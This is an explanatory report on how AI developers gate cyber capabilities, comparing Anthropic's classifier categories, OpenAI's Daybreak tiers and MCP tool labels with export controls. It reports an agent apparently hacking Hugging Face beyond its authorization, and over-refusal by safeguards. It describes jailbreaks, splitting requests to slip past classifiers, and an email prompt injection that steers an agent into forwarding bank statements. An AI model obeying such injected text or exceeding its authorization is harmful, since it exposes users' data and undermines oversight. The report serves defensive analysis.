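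The government has not said which test it used, so developers have had to respond without knowing. The official who spoke of a "Mythos level" seemed to mean a capability threshold set by comparison with other models. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners first at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

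## Anthropic's four categories of cyber requests

In July 2026, just after the government lifted its June order, Anthropic published a detailed list of the hacking-related requests that Fable 5 should and should not answer. It resembles an export-control list, but its entries describe actions instead of goods. Any customer can look up how Anthropic classifies ransomware or network scanning, whereas the Commerce Department never explained what put a model over its threshold.

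The list is applied by classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and intervene when the user asks for something potentially harmful or the model begins to produce it. Normally, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, then answers in place of an outright refusal, and the user is notified of the switch. The user is therefore offered a weaker product, as Chinese customers were with Nvidia's H20.

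### From ransomware to debugging

| Category | Some of the entries | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Making ransomware; running servers that control malware; moving stolen data to a device outside its owner's control | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would not easily find | Block everything until Anthropic can limit access to "known good actors" |
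| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but still block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Debugging; fixing known vulnerabilities; investigating a break-in; reverse-engineering malware | Allow everything, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic orders the categories by how much an action helps attackers compared with defenders. Ransomware is very useful to extortionists and nearly useless to security teams, while debugging helps all programmers and gives intruders little. The Wassenaar definition of intrusion software was based only on what a program does, so it covered security testers' tools as well as spyware. Who usually benefits is a better basis for a list, though it describes typical users and not the person making a particular request.

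Anthropic also considers potential damage when it classifies requests. It prohibits some techniques that it admits defenders regularly use, such as evading antivirus software, because these techniques can do great harm and often appear in real attacks.

The comparison is least helpful for high-risk dual use. Intruders break into systems by unexpected routes, and clients pay testers to do the same. Anthropic says that context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorization, separates the legitimate case from the harmful one. In July its controls were not yet good enough to act on that distinction, so Fable 5 blocked the whole category for everyone.

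The search of the web shop's code involves three of the four categories. Many tools can find code that puts a customer's input straight into a database query, so finding the flaw is low-risk. Writing an input that exploits it is high-risk, and patching it is benign. If the classifiers worked perfectly, Fable 5 would report the flaw to the owner, the tester and the intruder, leave the exploit to Opus 4.8, and help any of them with a patch. The owner would lose little, since she can repair the code without proof that somebody could break in, but the tester would lose the demonstration his client is paying for.

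### The safety margin

The classifiers also block many requests that Anthropic thinks are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this the safety margin, and a request has to look very clearly safe to be allowed. The margin covers much of the low-risk category.

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between catching intruders and blocking honest users. Suppose that 10,000 people ask about software flaws in a day and ten of them are intruders. A classifier that catches eight of the intruders might block one honest request in a hundred, or about 100 people. If Anthropic made the classifier strict enough to catch all ten, it might block one honest request in ten, or about 1,000 people. Stopping the last two intruders would add about 900 false positives. That may be worthwhile if those two would have attacked a hospital, but not if they could have done the same work with another model.

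The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. A minor jailbreak may unlock only the requests in the margin, which are mostly harmless. Anthropic counts the technique in the Amazon report as one of these minor jailbreaks.

Before the launch, Anthropic had said that making safeguards both strong and precise enough was "a major challenge". With Fable 5 it put strength ahead of precision, and made the margin much larger than in any earlier release so it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone. In its June announcement, Anthropic reported that requests fell back to Opus 4.8 in less than 5% of sessions on average, and conceded that some of these requests were harmless. After retraining, the classifiers blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged benign coding and debugging requests more often.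 Anthropic gave no figure for that increase.

Neither percentage is an error rate. The 5% combines correct and mistaken blocks, and it covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model as well as hacking. The 99% covers one technique that Anthropic had just trained the classifier to recognise. The launch tests provide better evidence about harmful requests that get through. People seeking a bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. An outside partner also sent single harmful requests, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. This is good evidence that the model resisted simple attacks, but it provides little information about how many honest users the classifiers blocked.

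### What users complained about

The burden also falls unevenly across users, which the average doesn't show. *Claude Fable 5*, by the security testing firm CovertSwarm, argues that an ordinary office worker will barely notice the 5%, but that for anyone in security "that 5% is the job". The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that Fable 5 handed over every turn of authorised exploitation work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had said the model would behave this way, so O'Reilly's test shows the burden created by the high-risk category itself, not a fault in the classifier.

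Other complaints do concern precision. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. The safeguards blocked more than a third of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted refusals as failures, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

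The next version gives the clearest measurement of how much the safeguards reduce performance on harmless tasks. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so any difference between their scores comes from the safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a developer's blog, paddo (2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

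Users knew when this happened, but at launch Fable 5 also had a hidden limit that weakened its answers on advanced AI development. Goldman reports that researchers called this sabotage, and Anthropic soon agreed to make the limit visible. Users who see a block can report a false positive or switch to another model, but someone who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may act on it.

### How the biology classifier became narrower

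Anthropic was able to remove much of the margin in biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked because Anthropic feared the model could help someone make a biological weapon and did not want to delay the whole release while it refined the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In August, these changes reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Users could then ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms.

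Most of the blocks had therefore come from a crude boundary, and better rules could remove them. The rest are harder to remove. Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, because good and bad projects in these fields can require the same work. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Even a classifier that has learned that a question about a cholesterol test is not about weapons cannot tell from a question about venom whether the person asking works for a drug company.

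### Split requests and 30-day retention

Khan's suppliers could not recognise a centrifuge from the few parts each of them made. A classifier that checks one request at a time has the same difficulty. *Navigating Dual-Use*, from the AI security company Irregular, gives the example of a port scanner, a program that checks which ports, or network entry points, are open on a computer. A user who expects a refusal can ask first for a script that counts through a list of numbers and then for code that connects to a given port. Each request looks ordinary, but the two pieces of code can be combined into a port scanner.

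In response, Anthropic required 30-day retention from June for all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability, including traffic through other companies' platforms. Anthropic says the data helps it detect attacks spread over many requests and find false positives. It promises not to train new models on the data, to log every time staff look at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

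Data retention can reveal a pattern that no single exchange shows, although often only after the model has answered. It also requires customers with confidential code to trust Anthropic with a copy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) lists data retention among the customer complaints the company tried to address. Some organisations now have exemptions, and Anthropic is developing a system that lets eligible organisations store the records in cloud infrastructure they control.

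### Uplift and the moving baseline

Vulnerability finding falls into two of the four categories. It is high-risk if other widely available models would not easily find the flaw, and low-risk otherwise. The category depends on uplift, meaning what the model adds beyond those other models, so the same request can change category when a competitor releases a new model.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model at that time and made it find the flaw when no other tool could, Anthropic would have rated the jailbreak as severe, because it gave an attacker something new and dangerous. An attacker who jailbreaks a model to do the same thing today gains nothing, since every scanner already detects Log4Shell. Anthropic's proposed severity scale gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak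 with no capability gain, regardless of how easy it is to use.

Export law has a similar concept called foreign availability. Under Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, it exists when a country can actually get an item of comparable quality from a non-American source, in quantities large enough to make the American control ineffective. A finding of foreign availability is a reason to lift the control.

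Anthropic's version of the foreign availability test is broader, since it counts any widely available model, including American ones and Anthropic's own. It is also less independent, because the Commerce Department assesses foreign availability for exporters, while Anthropic judges its own product and can sell more if it finds that rivals have caught up. If every developer used the others as its baseline, one careless release would loosen the rules for all of them. The best reply to these objections is that refusing to find a flaw that attackers can find elsewhere only leaves it unfixed for longer.

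Models with published weights have the most lasting effect on the baseline, because nobody can withdraw them. Kimi K2.7 could already find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. If a newer model with published weights, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, easily finds a flaw that earlier models missed, that flaw would move from high-risk to low-risk on Anthropic's list. Anthropic expected the baseline to rise. VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations* reports Anthropic's forecast that hacking ability at the Mythos level could become more common within six to 12 months.

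The moving baseline does not apply to exploits. Anthropic classifies exploit writing as high-risk regardless of what other models can do, even for exploits as easy as the one in the Amazon report. In Hoefer's terms, Anthropic uses an added-risk test for finding flaws and a capability test for exploiting them. Its reason is that a defender needs to know about a flaw to fix it but often doesn't need a working attack.

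### Three hard entries

Reverse-engineering malware means taking a malicious program apart to learn how it works. The July list classes this as benign but prohibits "debugging" malware. Suppose an analyst wants to know which servers a captured program contacts, but the program crashes before she can find out. She has to repair it enough to make it run, which could count as either reverse-engineering or debugging. The rules also seem to have changed. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for customers, warned that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis on the generally available models. Either Anthropic had reconsidered the entry on reverse-engineering, or its classifiers could not apply it correctly.

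Data exfiltration raises the question of authorization more directly. A company may hire testers to copy customer records out of its network to see whether anyone notices. The prohibited entry covers "stolen" data that leaves the owner's control. Read literally, it would not cover an exercise in which the owner agrees to the copying and controls the server that receives the records. But to a classifier, the upload looks the same as a theft, and the words "authorized exercise" in the request don't prove that the owner agreed. Intrusion software presented a similar difficulty when an item's entry came to depend on someone's permission. Anthropic avoided this difficulty in July by blocking both the exercise and the theft.

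Vulnerabilities that only this model can find are also hard to classify because uplift conflicts with the comparison between attackers and defenders. These flaws are the most valuable to an intruder because nobody has patched them, but the shop owner has no other way to learn of them. They are not rare. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a security firm tested the newest Mythos model and found that one in six of the confirmed bugs had been missed by every other leading model it tried. Anthropic accepts that defenders gain more than attackers when a finder discloses a flaw responsibly, so its case for blocking depends on the finders who would keep the flaw secret.

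The classifier also has to recognise such a flaw. The request "find vulnerabilities in my code" does not indicate how obscure the flaw will be, and no one can quickly check whether every rival model would have missed it. Anthropic uses complexity as a proxy for obscurity, aiming to block help with finding flaws that typically only top experts could identify. This is workable, but another model may easily find a complex flaw, and a simple one may have gone unnoticed for years.

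### Alternatives to allowing or refusing

Irregular argues that a developer has more choices than yes and no. It lists five responses:

- allow the request
- allow it and monitor the user
- allow it after some verification, from a phone number to a full identity check
- refuse it and monitor the user
- refuse it

The choice among them should depend on more than how harmful the request looks. Irregular suggests allowing roughly what an undergraduate course would teach, because that information is easy to find, and asking for verification above that level. The few people who need expert techniques mostly work for organisations that a developer can check. A long record of defensive work also counts in a user's favour, though an intruder who took over an old account would inherit that record.

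Irregular would consider refusing to write an exploit for a newly published vulnerability while allowing one for an old flaw that most systems should have patched. This complicates the lesson of Log4Shell. A model adds nothing by finding a flaw that is already public, but an exploit for that flaw is especially useful in the first days, before most owners have installed the patch. A rule based only on whether the flaw is public would therefore loosen restrictions too early.

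Anthropic has added another option, which is to give customers a model's results without direct access to the model. In August it began running Claude Security, a code-scanning service for business customers, on Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that users choose some code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but cannot ask the model for an exploit. This suits the shop owner. But an intruder with a business account and a stolen copy of the code could get the same list, and Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build exploits from vulnerability reports.

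### What changed with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released both models on 9 November 2026. Pogorelec reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, it has again removed false positives by drawing a more precise boundary between the requests it blocks and those it allows. Fable 5.2 still blocks requests for penetration testing and exploit writing and passes them to Opus 4.8, so it treats high-risk requests from the general public as Fable 5.1 did.

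It has changed for people whom Anthropic has verified. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access in October, and they now include Mythos 5.2. The current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes them:

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
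| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit writing, imitating real attackers | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users, after a review with the US government |

Anthropic names far fewer activities as forbidden at every level than there were prohibited entries in July. They include extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, but not antivirus evasion or exfiltration, though the page does not present them as a complete list. Still, a red team that imitates real attackers would need evasion and exfiltration, so Anthropic seems to have stopped banning some actions outright and started checking the user instead. Its reasons for rejecting an applicant also resemble those in export control, since they include the risk that somebody could divert the capabilities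 or that a government could compel access.

The web shop's hired tester can now get his exploit, but only if his firm qualifies for Red Team Access with evidence such as a testing accreditation, and then obtains separate approval to work for clients. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, though demand has made reviews slower. The approval covers the firm and the service it offers, not each network it tests. If the tester later uses the model against a shop that has not hired him, Anthropic would have to detect this from the traffic.

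## OpenAI's access tiers for verified security teams

Anthropic's July list sorted requests by the action involved, and finer checks on users came later. OpenAI based access on who the user was from the start. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxed some safeguards for individuals who passed an automated identity check and offered more permissive models to a limited set of organisations.

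OpenAI's reason was that a single cyber action rarely shows whether the person behind it is defending or attacking a system. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) adds that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy, and the level of access. An identity check doesn't reveal intent either, but it gives OpenAI a name to connect with any later misuse, which will bother many intruders but few honest testers.

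### From one pilot to two tiers

In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model trained to refuse fewer security requests, for vetted security companies and researchers. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses at different access levels to the same request, to write a working exploit for a published flaw in a popular web-development toolkit. By default, GPT-5.5 refused and offered harmless alternatives, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but still refused to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed, built a tool for attacking the site and tested it on a local server.

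OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, the restricted model, mainly to be more permissive than the public GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that an updated version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. Approved customers mostly got a model that refused fewer requests, with abilities close to those of the public model. A maker of pressure transducers can't similarly sell a gauge that is accurate only for approved buyers.

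In August OpenAI reorganised the levels into two tiers under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders, for work such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for exploit development and authorised attacks on systems, and includes models trained specially for security work.

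### What applicants show and what they get

An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass identity verification and log in with a physical security key. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Individuals can't apply for Red, though a few may have it as an exception.

An organisation applying for access may have to describe its security capabilities, its planned defensive work and the account it will use. OpenAI then considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The review therefore covers both end user and end use, but the applicant describes the use only in general terms, often before it knows which systems it will test.

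After a team is approved, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and the user then has to turn it on for the request. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the switch is off by default. A security tester can turn it on to attack a client's network and leave it off when writing invoices. This reduces how much ordinary work runs with weaker safeguards, but nobody checks the user's purpose when the switch is turned on.

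The table shows some of the combinations that OpenAI listed at the end of November 2026.

| Model | Daybreak off or not approved | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

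How often a model refuses requests depends on both the model and the user's access tier, much as an exporter using the Country Chart needs both the item's reason for control and its destination. The table also changes as OpenAI releases new models. Users with Blue approval get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, so the approval becomes less useful over time unless OpenAI extends it to newer models.

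For the most advanced work, Blue makes almost no difference. OpenAI tested how often its models respond to requests such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them without Blue and 2.0% with it. Blue removes the separate filters around the model, but the model's training still leads it to refuse. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, so even customers with the highest approval could expect many refusals. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers complained about them. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models.

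These percentages measure only how often a model answers rather than refuses. GPT-5.6-Cyber would score the same 95% if every user were an intruder, so safety at this level depends heavily on whom OpenAI approves and how it monitors them afterwards.

### Conditions that resemble licence terms

An approved customer may not resell Daybreak, relay other people's requests through it, build it into a product for outsiders or give a client access. It must also use the workspace or project named in its approval. These terms work like a ban on re-export, because they stop an approved user from supplying people OpenAI has never checked. Such a ban is arguably more important for a model than for a pump, because a buyer can resell a pump only once, while a single approved account could relay requests from hundreds of strangers under the approved customer's name.

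*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one route to outside customers, in which approved partners such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike can use the models in their own products and services. The client gets the partner's work but not access to the model. Depending on the job, safeguards can include identity checks, a defined scope for the test, logging and human oversight. A small firm can therefore benefit without applying to OpenAI, but OpenAI relies on the partner to know the client. In April, OpenAI had warned that it may know less about who is using its models, and why, when customers reach them through other companies' platforms.

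The broadest condition is in the Cyber Abuse Policy, which approved users must accept. It forbids compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. The ban includes dual-use activity "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Like a catch-all rule, it applies to any action, whether or not it is listed. For example, a tester hired to attack a client's website would break the policy by also attacking the client's bank.

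The wording is close to the condition on License Exception ACE, the American exception for cybersecurity exports. ACE depends on what the seller knows or has reason to know about the buyer, whereas OpenAI's policy binds the user, who is much more likely to know whether the owner gave permission. That makes the policy fairer than a rule that requires a pump maker to guess. It is no easier to enforce, because users who deliberately break it won't report themselves and OpenAI has to detect the breach.

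### Validated end users in China

American export law also has a scheme for trusted users, the Validated End-User (VEU) programme, which the government created in 2007 and which covers China and India. Suppliers can ship specified items to an approved facility without individual licences. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Validated End-User Program FAQs*, the facility's operator must promise to use the items only for civil purposes, keep records and admit American officials for inspections. Approval is for specific items at specific addresses, so a company can't move a machine to another of its plants unless that plant is approved too. This is similar to OpenAI's rule about named workspaces.

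An export-control inspector has to visit a factory to see whether a machine is still there. OpenAI can monitor requests on its own servers, but it can't tell from a request whether the user has a contract with the target's owner.

CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote of a committee of government departments to grant a company VEU status, but only a majority vote to remove it. The status has no expiry date, and the government can change or revoke it at any time.

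One reason to keep that power is that a judgement about a company can become outdated. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC was once a validated end user. It left the list at its own request, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) states that the removal was not a response to activities of concern. Four years later, the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds China's SMIC to the Entity List* (2020) cited evidence of dealings between SMIC and organisations of concern in China's military industry. The government now wanted to keep technology from a company that had passed the review in its early years, though this doesn't show that SMIC misused anything it had received as a validated end user.

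In August 2025 the government announced that it would remove three plants in China from the validated end-user programme at the end of the year, without accusing Samsung or SK Hynix of misconduct. Two were listed under the Korean companies' names and one under Intel's, although SK Hynix had already acquired it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) called the programme a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage, because no American-owned plant had the same privilege. The bureau said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not expansion or better technology.

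In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security revoked validated end-user authorizations in China without prior notice or public comment, and estimated that this would produce 1,000 more licence applications a year (*Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*). Officials then introduced annual approvals, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*, so Samsung and SK Hynix had to renew a status that had been open-ended.

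Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reports that Samsung and SK Hynix were increasing equipment spending at their Chinese memory plants through 2027, even as access to Western tools became less predictable. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026) describes a dispute over an empty cleanroom that SK Hynix had built in 2023. The company argued that installing machines there would not count as expansion, but in November officials had neither approved nor formally refused the licence. SK Hynix was also still negotiating its 2027 licence for maintenance equipment.

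A trusted user under export controls can build a factory that depends on its status, keep its promises, and still lose that status because policy has changed. A security team that relies on Daybreak faces a similar but smaller risk. OpenAI states that even a contract or purchase does not guarantee access. It has also removed some individual Blue accounts while correcting a technical fault in its own verification process. It apologised and invited the affected users to reapply under its current requirements, but did not promise to approve them.

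### Stolen accounts, insiders and false claims

When access depends on identity, an approved account becomes worth stealing. OpenAI's main defence for individuals is a physical key holding a login credential that nobody can copy to another device. A credential stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. A thief with only a password couldn't log in, and a user who recovers an account with a recovery key must wait 48 hours. The key is much less useful against account sharing, because an approved user can lend it to a friend or log in and let the friend use the account.

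Organisations have more ways to lose control of access because their programs can reach the models with an API key, a string of characters that is easy to copy. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires requests to come from approved network addresses, so someone who copied the key would still have to send requests from inside the customer's network.

Neither precaution stops an employee of an approved firm from using the model against a company that never hired the firm. An organisation can limit this risk by enabling Daybreak only for the staff who need it, and OpenAI monitors use. OpenAI's August announcement gives no figures on misuse by approved users, so readers cannot judge from it how well the monitoring works.

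An agent can also exceed its authorization even when the user is honest. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was still investigating how its tools had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, but it acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. Verifying customers does not address misalignment. OpenAI encourages customers to isolate the agent and have software review the agent's riskier actions before they run.

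False claims to own a target are harder to deal with. In OpenAI's May example, the request to attack a live website gave the site's address but no proof of permission. Users attest that their work is authorized, and OpenAI advises them to specify which systems the agent may touch, but both statements come from the person who might be lying. None of OpenAI's listed safeguards requires confirmation from the target's owner. OpenAI could ask users to prove control of a website by placing a code on it, which a hired tester could get the client to do. That wouldn't work for the stolen source code in the vulnerability search, because a copy of a program isn't tied to a site that its owner controls. New companies are a related weakness, as they were for the Entity List, because an intruder can register a plausible security firm and apply in its name.

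Stricter checks would catch some of these people but exclude more applicants who are honest. In April OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it wanted clear, objective criteria. Proof of identity is one, but an applicant's ability to strengthen the broader ecosystem is a matter of judgement, and that criterion probably favours large, well-known firms. An independent researcher who writes exploits to convince software makers that a flaw is real can apply for Blue, but the models built for that work are in Red.

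She may be missing a lot. The security firm SpecterOps, an OpenAI partner, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to do research that older models had worked on intermittently for weeks without success. OpenAI chose to publish that testimonial, but it also used the model to find two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser.

OpenAI offers smaller defenders some help through the partners and through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which commits $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services. A subsidy may help a hospital or a water company, but it doesn't make an independent researcher eligible for Red. OpenAI said in April that it was expanding trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. These are planned figures, and they don't include how many legitimate applicants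 OpenAI has turned away.

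## Tool labels and command review in agent software

Daybreak's tiers determine which customers can use OpenAI's more permissive models, but not what an approved customer's agent may do in each tool call. Two widely used systems address that. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, lets developers label each tool by its risks, regardless of who uses it, much like an item list. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, tries to check authorization one action at a time by having a second AI model compare the agent's riskier commands with what the user asked for.

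### Four labels and their defaults

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that offers tools to agents, such as tools for searching a mailbox or sending a message. The user works in a separate application, the client, which passes the agent's tool calls to the server. Since March 2025, server authors have been able to attach four yes-or-no labels to each tool. The table lists each label's default value and uses that maintainers suggest on the MCP blog.

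| Label | Question it answers | Default | What a client could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave everything as it was? | No | Skip the confirmation if the answer is yes |
| Destructive | If the tool changes things, can it do more than add to them? | Yes | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure if the answer is yes |
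| Open-world | Does the tool deal with outside people or systems? | Yes | Check the results for untrusted content |

By default, a client should treat an unlabelled tool as one that can destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. Under export law, by contrast, most unlisted goods are classified as EAR99 and ship freely.

Tool authors label their own tools, much as exporters classify their own goods. The protocol doesn't check these labels, so a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, therefore requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When developers first discussed the labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. The developers decided to call every label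 a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

A company can rely on the tool labels from servers it runs itself, but somebody who installs a stranger's server can't. Believing an unknown author's warning that a tool is destructive carries little risk, but believing an assurance that it is safe could lead to serious harm. So the labels help least with unfamiliar tools, the ones users would most like to know about.

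### An email search and the tools around it

Even a correct label can mislead. Suppose a trustworthy server accurately labels its search_emails tool read-only, so a client runs it without asking the user. If the agent has no other tools, a stranger's email can at worst distort the summary the user reads.

The user then connects a second server, for an unrelated job, that can send messages. A stranger's email tells the agent to find the user's bank statements and forward them. Language models can't reliably distinguish such text from the user's own instructions, so the agent may comply. If it does, it will use the search tool to steal the statements, even though the tool works as before and its label is still accurate.

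Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta". A mailbox search supplies the first two, and the messaging tool supplies the third. Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers conclude that a tool's risk depends on what else is in the session. MCP users routinely connect several servers at once, so they assemble these combinations by accident, whereas Khan's network had to divide its centrifuge order deliberately.

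A client could respond by tracking the whole session. For example, once the agent had read a stranger's email, the client could require approval for every tool that sends data out. The open-world label helps a little because it marks tools that reach outsiders, but none of the four labels marks private data. An interest group on labels, whose members include people from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, is considering six proposals for changes, though it can only make recommendations. According to its page on the Model Context Protocol site, the group is also discussing whether labels should change between calls and whether results should have labels too. A label on a result could mark a particular email as coming from a stranger, which a label on the search tool can't do.

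### Missing labels and missing prompts

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the labels of 98,291 tools from every remote server they could reach in the official MCP registry. About 74% of the tools had at least one label, but a single publisher had supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four labels on each. Excluding that publisher's tools, 53% had at least one label. Only 3.1% of all tools were labeled as destructive.

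Results were similar for servers that run on the user's own computer. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 of them at random and got 195 to start. Those 195 servers had 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no labels. Every server had labels on all its tools or on none, so labeling seems to depend more on the developer's habits than on the tool.

Missing labels can do harm because most clients don't apply the cautious defaults. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how 41 open-source clients and toolkits handle an ordinary MCP call. In 32 of them, the call went ahead without anyone's approval, and only Codex used the labels to decide whether to ask. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but it doesn't enforce this. Some server authors told users they had left confirmation to the client,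 while many clients left it to the server.

Yao and colleagues also calculated the effect of the cautious defaults. They paired 25 applications with a sample of destructive tools and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. That share would fall to 5.4% if every application asked for approval of any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. But the applications would also interrupt users much more often. Among tools that had looked destructive but turned out to be harmless, the share that triggered an approval request would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

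### What 177,000 tools do

Even with better labelling, the tools themselves would still pose a problem. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) used a language model to sort 177,436 public MCP tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026, by what they let an agent do. About 51% were perception tools, which read data, 13% were reasoning tools, which analyse it, and 36% were action tools, which change something outside the agent. Over that period, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads.

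Downloads are a rough measure of use. Stein could match them to only about a fifth of the servers. They also count installations, so a tool that a developer tries once counts as much as one that an agent calls all day. These limitations probably don't reverse the trend, because it is large.

Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer. They made up 14% of the tools but 45% of the downloads. Stein points out that a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has a clear risk profile, whereas a browser can fetch a file the user needs or a piece of malware. Accurate labels would describe the browser tool as capable of changing things, possibly destructive, and open to the world, whether the agent was checking the weather or closing the user's bank account. Telling these calls apart requires looking at each one.

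### Auto mode's three tiers

Claude Code does much of its work through the command line, its most general tool. It used to ask the user before running each command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and that many stopped reading them closely. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with three tiers of automatic review.

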